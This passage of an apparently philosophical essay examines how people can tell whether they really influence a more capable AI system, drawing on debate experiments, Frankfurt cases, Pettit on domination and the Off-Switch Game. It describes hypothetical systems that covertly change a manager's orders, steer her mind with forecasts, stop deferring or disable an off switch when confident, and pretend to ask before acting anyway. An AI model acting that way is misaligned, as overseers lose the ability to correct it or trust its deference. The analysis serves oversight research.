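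Combining judges looked more promising. When the researchers grouped people's answers and took a weighted vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having the judges discuss the debate with each other first did not improve the results. More confident judges were also somewhat more accurate. Those who gave their final answer a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

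In Rahman and colleagues' tests of single advisers, being persuaded was weak evidence that the adviser was right. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the adviser argued for the right one, but judges who started with the right answer also switched 51% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one. If an adviser who disagrees with you is equally likely to be right or wrong, being persuaded has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, which raises the chance that he is right to only 60%. Debate did better than the adviser mainly among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics, the final scores were 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with the adviser, a difference that could easily be chance.

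An adviser that is wrong half the time is also easier to outperform than a real one. If the system is usually right, a judge may do best by accepting all its answers, so oversight is only worthwhile if it improves on that. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that their AI model was right most of the time but not always. The model alone answered 75% of the questions correctly, while people who could question it got 71%. Showing them arguments for both answers made no significant difference overall, but it seemed to help when the model was wrong. In a second study, people who searched online to check a system's answers became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

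A judge who always defers to a system that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time, but she has no influence over the answers. If she tries to influence them, she may make them worse. Seeing arguments for both sides made people more likely to overrule the model when it was wrong, but other effects offset this gain.

Judges also respond to how an argument sounds. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit common weaknesses in human judgement. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was the truthful side, and only 30% of people could identify the rewritten side. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at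 least one AI judge, so an average rewrite might have less effect. However, they did not tailor the speeches to individual judges, as a capable system might.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, but the stories in which the truthful side spoke first may simply have been easier to solve. There were only four stories, and the order was fixed for each, with the truthful side first in two and second in the other two. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This fits with the 2024 experiment, in which verified quotations helped, although people who are good at detective stories may just pay more attention to physical evidence.

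Larger gaps in ability make supervision harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that tested four kinds of oversight, each as a game between a supervisor and a system. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. The exact rates may not carry over to work where skill is harder to measure, but the decline is what one would expect.

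If two debaters argued over whether the manager's advice had changed the delivery plan, either could help her most by pointing to something she could check herself. For instance, one might tell her that the hospitals' own server holds a draft from before she sent her advice. If that draft matched the final plan, she would have good evidence that her advice hadn't changed it. She still wouldn't know what the system would have done if she had asked for the opposite.

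## When the system would have done the same without you

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a man, Jones, who does what somebody else wants without ever learning that he had no alternative. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but prefers not to reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If he sees that Jones will decide on something else, Black will use a threat, a potion or direct interference with Jones's brain to make him do what Black wants. Otherwise, Black will do nothing. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never acts.

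Black needs a way to predict Jones's decision. Frankfurt suggests that Jones may have been in the same situation many times, and that his face always twitched before he decided one way and never before he decided the other. Frankfurt adds that a machine could do Black's job.

Suppose the blood-stock manager writes the delivery orders herself, while a far more capable system monitors her drafts. The system has worked out that the northern clinics should come first. If she starts to favour the south, it will show her a forecast meant to change her mind, and if that fails, it will alter the order before the drivers see it. On Friday she decides on the north for good reasons of her own, and the vans go north. The system didn't intervene, but she had no influence over where the vans went, because they would have gone north whatever she decided.

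An observant spectator could in principle catch a magician crossing the piles of cards, but the manager has no action to catch, because the system would have acted only on Friday, and Friday never came.

### Why agreement shows so little

A system follows a person if it does what she asks even when it would have chosen something else. It merely concurs if it does what she asks only when it would have done so anyway. Whenever she asks for what the system would have chosen anyway, both kinds of system behave identically. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1, even after a thousand such occasions, so she has no evidence about which kind she is dealing with.

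The manager usually can't see what the system would have chosen without her, but a long record of granted requests may still be evidence that she influences it. Suppose she expects that a system left to itself would choose differently from her 3% of the time, and that one that merely concurs would openly make its own choice on those occasions. A system that follows her would grant all of 100 requests, while one that merely concurs would do so with probability 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 5%. An unbroken record would then favor influence with a likelihood ratio of about 21, but only because she expects the system would have chosen differently on about three of the hundred requests. If she has no reason to expect any disagreement, the record is not evidence of her influence.

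With a system like Black, a person's record of granted requests is worthless as evidence of her influence, even if she and the system would often have disagreed. Whenever she was about to ask for something other than what the system already planned to do, it would have changed her mind first. She would remember a hundred requests, all granted, without knowing which ones she had made only because the system steered her.

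She can learn more by asking for something the system would not have chosen. Jon Edwards could do this in correspondence chess because he could see which move his engine preferred. If she doesn't know the system's preference, she can use the randomised test, because one of its two opposite instructions will usually go against that preference. A system like Black would then have to wait for the coin to land and tamper with the instruction or the deliveries, which is easier to catch than a change of mind.

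But Black cares about only one of Jones's acts and would presumably leave the rest alone. A system could likewise follow the manager on twenty ordinary weekends and overrule her on the twenty-first, when the decision matters more. By disagreeing with the system, she learns most about decisions like the ones she tested.

The other remedy is to inspect the mechanism. Black's plan leaves no trace in what Jones does, but someone who searched Black might find a potion in his pocket. Likewise, if a programmer wrote a rule for intervening, someone who read the program could find the rule even if it had never run. This is much harder with a system that learned its behaviour from data, because there may be no single line that contains the rule. An inspector who found nothing would need to know how likely she was to miss such a mechanism before she could conclude that it was absent.

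Another possible clue comes from a well-known objection to Frankfurt, the "flicker of freedom". According to the lecture notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, its defenders reply that Black has to detect some sign of what Jones is about to decide, and that Jones could have avoided giving it. So Jones influences whether Black intervenes, but not what Jones ends up doing. Frankfurt accepts that this much is up to Jones. Such a sign is useful to the manager only if she can see it. She could write down her first inclination before opening the system's forecasts, then check how often a forecast reversed it. Frequent reversals, always towards the system's plan, would be a warning, although good advice from a better forecaster would produce much the same pattern.

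### Acting for one's own reasons

Frankfurt invented Black to attack the principle of alternate possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) states the principle as the claim that people are morally responsible only for actions they could have avoided. This seems to explain why people accept excuses such as "I had no choice". But a circumstance can make an action unavoidable without causing it. Jones had no choice, yet Black played no part in what he did, so Frankfurt thinks Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

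Defining influence as a difference in outcomes leaves out whether someone actually caused the outcome. On the Friday in the example, the drivers read the manager's order and drove north because of it, and everything would have happened the same way without the system. Suppose that on another Friday the system sent the vans north an hour before she wrote anything. Her influence is zero on both days, but she caused the deliveries only on the first.

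The manager can sometimes establish that she was the actual cause of a delivery even when she can't establish that she had influence. She can trace the cause with an accurate record of what happened, such as when the drivers received her order, but to measure her influence she needs to know what would have happened if she had written something else.

Even the first task can be hard when the causes are inside a person's head. In an earlier version of the story, Jones makes a decision, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does what he has already decided to do. The threat would have been enough to make him act, but he acts on his original reasons. Frankfurt admits that it would be very difficult for anyone to know whether Jones acted because of his own decision, the threat or both. A manager has the same difficulty if she leans towards the north and then reads a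 persuasive forecast that recommends it, and her memory of her reasons may not help much.

If Frankfurt is right, "the system would have done it anyway" is a poor excuse. A manager who knowingly sends blood to the wrong place is to blame even if the system would have made sure it went there. By the same reasoning, she can deserve credit for a good decision that made no difference. Frankfurt would still excuse someone who acted only because she had no alternative.

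Philosophers still dispute this. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that Frankfurt's argument is bad and that nobody who starts with the commonsense principle should give it up because of such stories. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) accepts that a person can be responsible without control, but denies that this makes responsibility compatible with a world in which earlier causes determine everything. The manager doesn't need to settle that dispute, because she can cause something that would have happened without her, whether or not she is to blame for it.

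### Influence by permission

Now suppose Black keeps the potion but has decided to let Jones do as he likes. Jones has complete influence over his own action, because if he had decided differently, he would have acted differently. The philosopher Philip Pettit would say Jones still isn't free.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, says that one agent dominates another's choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. Interfering includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. His example is an employer who could fire employees for their political opinions, so that they can speak freely at election time only because the employer is willing to let them. The ancient Romans likewise considered slaves unfree however much latitude their masters gave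 them.

Pettit has also used the example of Nora, from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. As Prospect recounts, her husband Torvald has tremendous power over her, yet he denies her nothing. Nora's measured influence over her own days might be near 100 percentage points. She would pass the randomised test easily, because what happens depends on what she asks for. But Torvald could reduce her influence to zero tomorrow by changing his mind.

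A test of influence therefore can't reveal domination, since it shows what the stronger party does, not what it could do. To check for domination, the blood-stock manager would have to ask what she could do if the system stopped complying. She might be able to switch it off, send the vans herself or appeal to somebody with power over its operator. If she can do none of these, she has influence only as long as the system or its operator allows it.

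Pettit points out that a person can learn only afterwards that somebody had this power over her, and so can be unfree without knowing it. He contrasts domination with what the philosopher Niko Kolodny calls subordination, which exists only if the people involved register the difference in power, for example when the weaker one feels fear or gratitude. A person could therefore often tell that she was subordinated, but she might not recognise that she was dominated. On Kolodny's account, an AI system couldn't subordinate anybody, because only individual human beings can stand in that relation. Pettit's account requires the dominating agent to know that it has the power. It may be unclear whether an AI system meets that condition, but the company that runs it probably does.

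Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's idea to a superintelligent system that wishes people well. He compares the people living under it to the pets of kind owners. He argues that they would not be free even if the system asked them what they wanted and then did it. A government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if they can check it, and in the end overthrow it, which by assumption nobody could do to a superintelligence. Designing the system to be incapable of wanting to harm people might help, but he doubts anyone could do this, and it might lock in a mistaken idea of what is good for them. He concludes that a real risk of creating superintelligence is a reason to stop the research that might lead to it.

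Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that the same argument would give people a reason to hope there is no God, since nobody could overthrow God either. He also imagines two futures in which humanity becomes decadent and decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. In one, a friendly system that can't act against human interests lets this happen. In the other, the system stops it. The second future is better, although the system dominates the people in it. Luck suggests that people should want as much freedom as they can have while a well-motivated power still steps in when that is right, much as parents do with children.

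This shows that freedom isn't the only thing that matters, which Sparrow could accept. It doesn't show that people in the second future are free, or that they could know they had the right kind of master. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be that kind of master. As long as it never interfered, a system that would interfere only for a good reason would look the same as one that would interfere for a bad reason.

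### When a benevolent system stops asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a system that wants to serve people would leave decisions to them without anyone forcing it to. In the game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to her is *U*. She knows *U*, but the robot knows only how probable the different values are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off.

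If she decides perfectly, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so asking her is worth the average of whichever is larger, *U* or 0. Without her, the robot has to choose between acting and switching itself off on the basis of the average value of *U*. Its gain from deferring is therefore

$$E[\max(U, 0)] - \max(E[U], 0),$$

where *E* means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. This can never be negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action might be good and might be bad, for the same reason that free and accurate information never hurts a decision-maker.

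Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10, and the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that it is worth +10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 on average. Asking a perfect judge first is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, because she stops the action if it is bad. If the robot is 99% sure, acting is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9, so it gains only 0.1 by asking.

People also make mistakes. Suppose that the human gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, and write *p* for the robot's confidence that the action is good and *e* for her error rate. She lets a good action through with probability *p*(1 − *e*) and a bad one with probability (1 − *p*)*e*, so asking her is worth

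$$10\,[\,p(1-e) - (1-p)e\,] = 10(p - e).$$

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Asking a perfect judge | Asking a judge who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

Acting at once is worth 10(2*p* − 1). If the robot thinks the action is more likely good than bad, asking is better than acting only when *e* is smaller than 1 − *p*, meaning the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot. At 99% confidence, asking her would be worth less than acting at once.

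So a system can stop asking people because it is benevolent. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. Someone who works with a far more capable system may be in a somewhat similar position to the toddler. But the flat 5% error rate may understate her reliability when the stakes are high. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mainly when little is at stake, which gives the robot more reason to ask about important things.

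When the robot asks the human and obeys, what happens depends entirely on her answer. Even then, a perfect judge would stop 40 in every 100 actions when the robot is 60% confident, and only one in 100 when it is 99% confident. Once the robot no longer gains by asking, she has no say, though she gets what she wants 99% of the time.

Making the robot less sure of itself isn't enough to fix this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with too little confidence becomes ineffective, especially when it has more actions to choose from. In their model, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch, which they note is an important limitation. If it had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself. A system that has read years of someone's messages has many other sources of information about what that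 person wants.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later recast the problem so that chance first picks the value of the action and only the human sees it. This shows how much the case for deferring depends on her knowing something the robot doesn't. If the manager can't follow a delivery plan, she may know what she cares about but not whether the plan would achieve it, so the system could know more about *U* than she does.

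In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human instead sends a message about her preferences, and the robot uses it to estimate what the action is worth to her. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If she isn't, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty is not always enough. In the table, a robot that is 99% sure is still uncertain, yet it does better without a judge who errs 5% of the time.

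### When the system predicts what she wants

A system that has stopped asking its user what she wants may still do it because it has predicted her answer. As with the writing assistant, whether this counts as influence depends on which of her inputs we change.

Suppose the system predicts the blood-stock manager's preference correctly 98% of the time, whichever part of the region she favours, and sends the blood before she says anything. Her statement then has no influence, because the vans have already left. Her preference still has an influence of 96 percentage points, because the vans go north 98% of the time when she prefers the north and 2% of the time when she prefers the south. If the system had waited for her instruction and she had given the wrong one 5% of the time, her preference would have had less influence, at 95 − 5, or 90 points.

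A correct prediction isn't enough to give someone influence, however. Suppose that 90 out of 100 managers favour the north, and a cruder system always sends the blood north regardless of who is in charge. The 90 get what they want, but none of them has any influence, because the system would have sent the blood north even if they had favoured the south. They are lucky in Barry's sense. Only the ten who favour the south could discover this from where the blood goes. The other 90 would have to find out whether the prediction depended on anything about them.

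The online essay *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* compares two pictures of life with such a system, without choosing between them. In one, people keep real control because developers limit the system's power or shield human decisions from it. In the other, people's control is an illusion, because the system can predict them better than they predict themselves and can bring about whatever outcome it wants. But predicting people and controlling outcomes are different abilities. Knowing that a friend always orders coffee doesn't take away her influence over what she drinks. She would lose it only if somebody used that prediction to make sure she got coffee whatever she ordered. One reader replied that a system could be able to manipulate people but not want to. Another suggested that it might deliberately limit its predictions, because people dislike feeling that their choices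 are predetermined.

In his 2009 essay *Free to Optimize*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky separated prediction from control. He imagined an AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you $250 and leaves. You could say that you made 99.975% of the money, or that your work made no difference, because the AI would have given you the whole million if you had been going to do nothing.

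Compare this with an AI that gives everybody a fixed sum.

| The AI's policy | Your total if you earn $999,750 | Your total if you earn nothing | Difference your work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Give you $250 regardless | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |
| Give you $1,000,000 regardless | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

A hard worker has the same experience under the first two policies. She gets $250, earns the rest and ends up with a million dollars. The third AI gives her far more help than the first but also leaves her with more influence, because every dollar she earns adds a dollar to her total.

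The defender of the first view can reply that the AI has already left, so if you stopped working now, you would have only $250. Yudkowsky connects this to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor decides how much money to put in a box before you choose, based on what it expects you to choose. Your work makes a difference of $999,750 if we vary only what you do after the AI has gone, but no difference if we vary the kind of worker you are, which is what the AI predicted. The blood deliveries give the opposite result, since changing the manager's values would change almost everything, even though nothing she says after the vans have left makes a difference.

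The right way to vary the input depends on the purpose. If the manager mainly wants the blood to go where she thinks it should, she should care about the influence of her values. If you want to have earned your million, you should care whether your work made the difference, and a helper who makes up every shortfall has taken that away from you.

### Whether real influence matters

If the outcomes are good and everyone feels influential, it isn't obvious that anything is missing. Robert Nozick gives a reason to think something is in his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagines a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank and believed it was all real. Most people say they wouldn't plug in for life. Nozick took this to show that people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

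A system that gave people good results and a false feeling of influence would be a milder version of the machine, because the blood would really arrive and only their part in it would be an illusion. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky argues that people can care about the world and not only about their own states of mind, so they can want to steer their lives and not just believe that they do. He suggests that the best help might be a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to use for their own purposes. Like gravity, these rules wouldn't adjust to what anybody wants. Such a world would also make influence easier to detect, since the same action would keep having the same effect.

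Yudkowsky's essay *Amputation of Destiny* discusses the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels where superintelligent Minds run nearly everything. Yudkowsky complains that the Minds don't need the humans, yet "the humans need to be needed". He compares them to the children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who are supposed to help the lion Aslan defeat the White Witch, though Aslan could have done it without them. He thinks giving people small jobs that a Mind could instantly do better wouldn't solve the problem. He would keep the Minds off the humans' playing field, or else create people who don't mind having Minds above them.

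Hedonists, who think that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences affect how well a life goes for the person living it, can answer that none of this shows that real influence matters. People may refuse Nozick's machine because they don't trust it, or because they are attached to the life they have. Someone who learned that she was already living in the machine might not want to leave for an unfamiliar life outside. Wanting something also doesn't mean that getting it will make your life better. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a serious illness and hoping that he recovers. If he recovers but you never hear of it, you got what you wanted, but your life isn't obviously better.

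Hedonists also have a reason to care about the feeling of influence, because people enjoy it. One reader of *Amputation of Destiny* proposed simulations in which everybody could be a hero, with digital companions whose admiration was real. If hedonists are right, that might be an excellent life. The page on *Fun Theory*, the discussion that Yudkowsky's essays belong to, calls it a common mistake to maximise only one thing people value, such as happiness. But this assumes that things other than happiness matter in themselves, which hedonists deny.

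A reader of *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* would rather have a good AI make the big decisions than flawed officials, since he doesn't make them either way. Most people do have almost no influence over national policy now, but voters together can have a lot, and they can remove officials who turn out badly. Even someone who cares only about happiness has reason to want that protection unless she is sure the system will stay good.

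Real influence matters to many people, whether or not it makes their lives better, and a system that served their wishes would have to take that into account. In the earlier example of a robot that is 99% sure of its action and a human who errs 5% of the time, acting at once is worth 9.8 and asking 9.4. If the human values making the decision herself at more than 0.4, the robot should ask her, even though asking will sometimes lead to a worse result.

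A robot that cared only about her experience would do better to pretend to ask and then do what it had already chosen, which would give her both the 9.8 and the pleasure of deciding. Whenever she approved the action, her experience would be the same as with an honest robot. She would refuse about 6% of the time, mostly by mistake. The honest robot would then stop, while the other would go ahead without telling her or change her mind before she could refuse.
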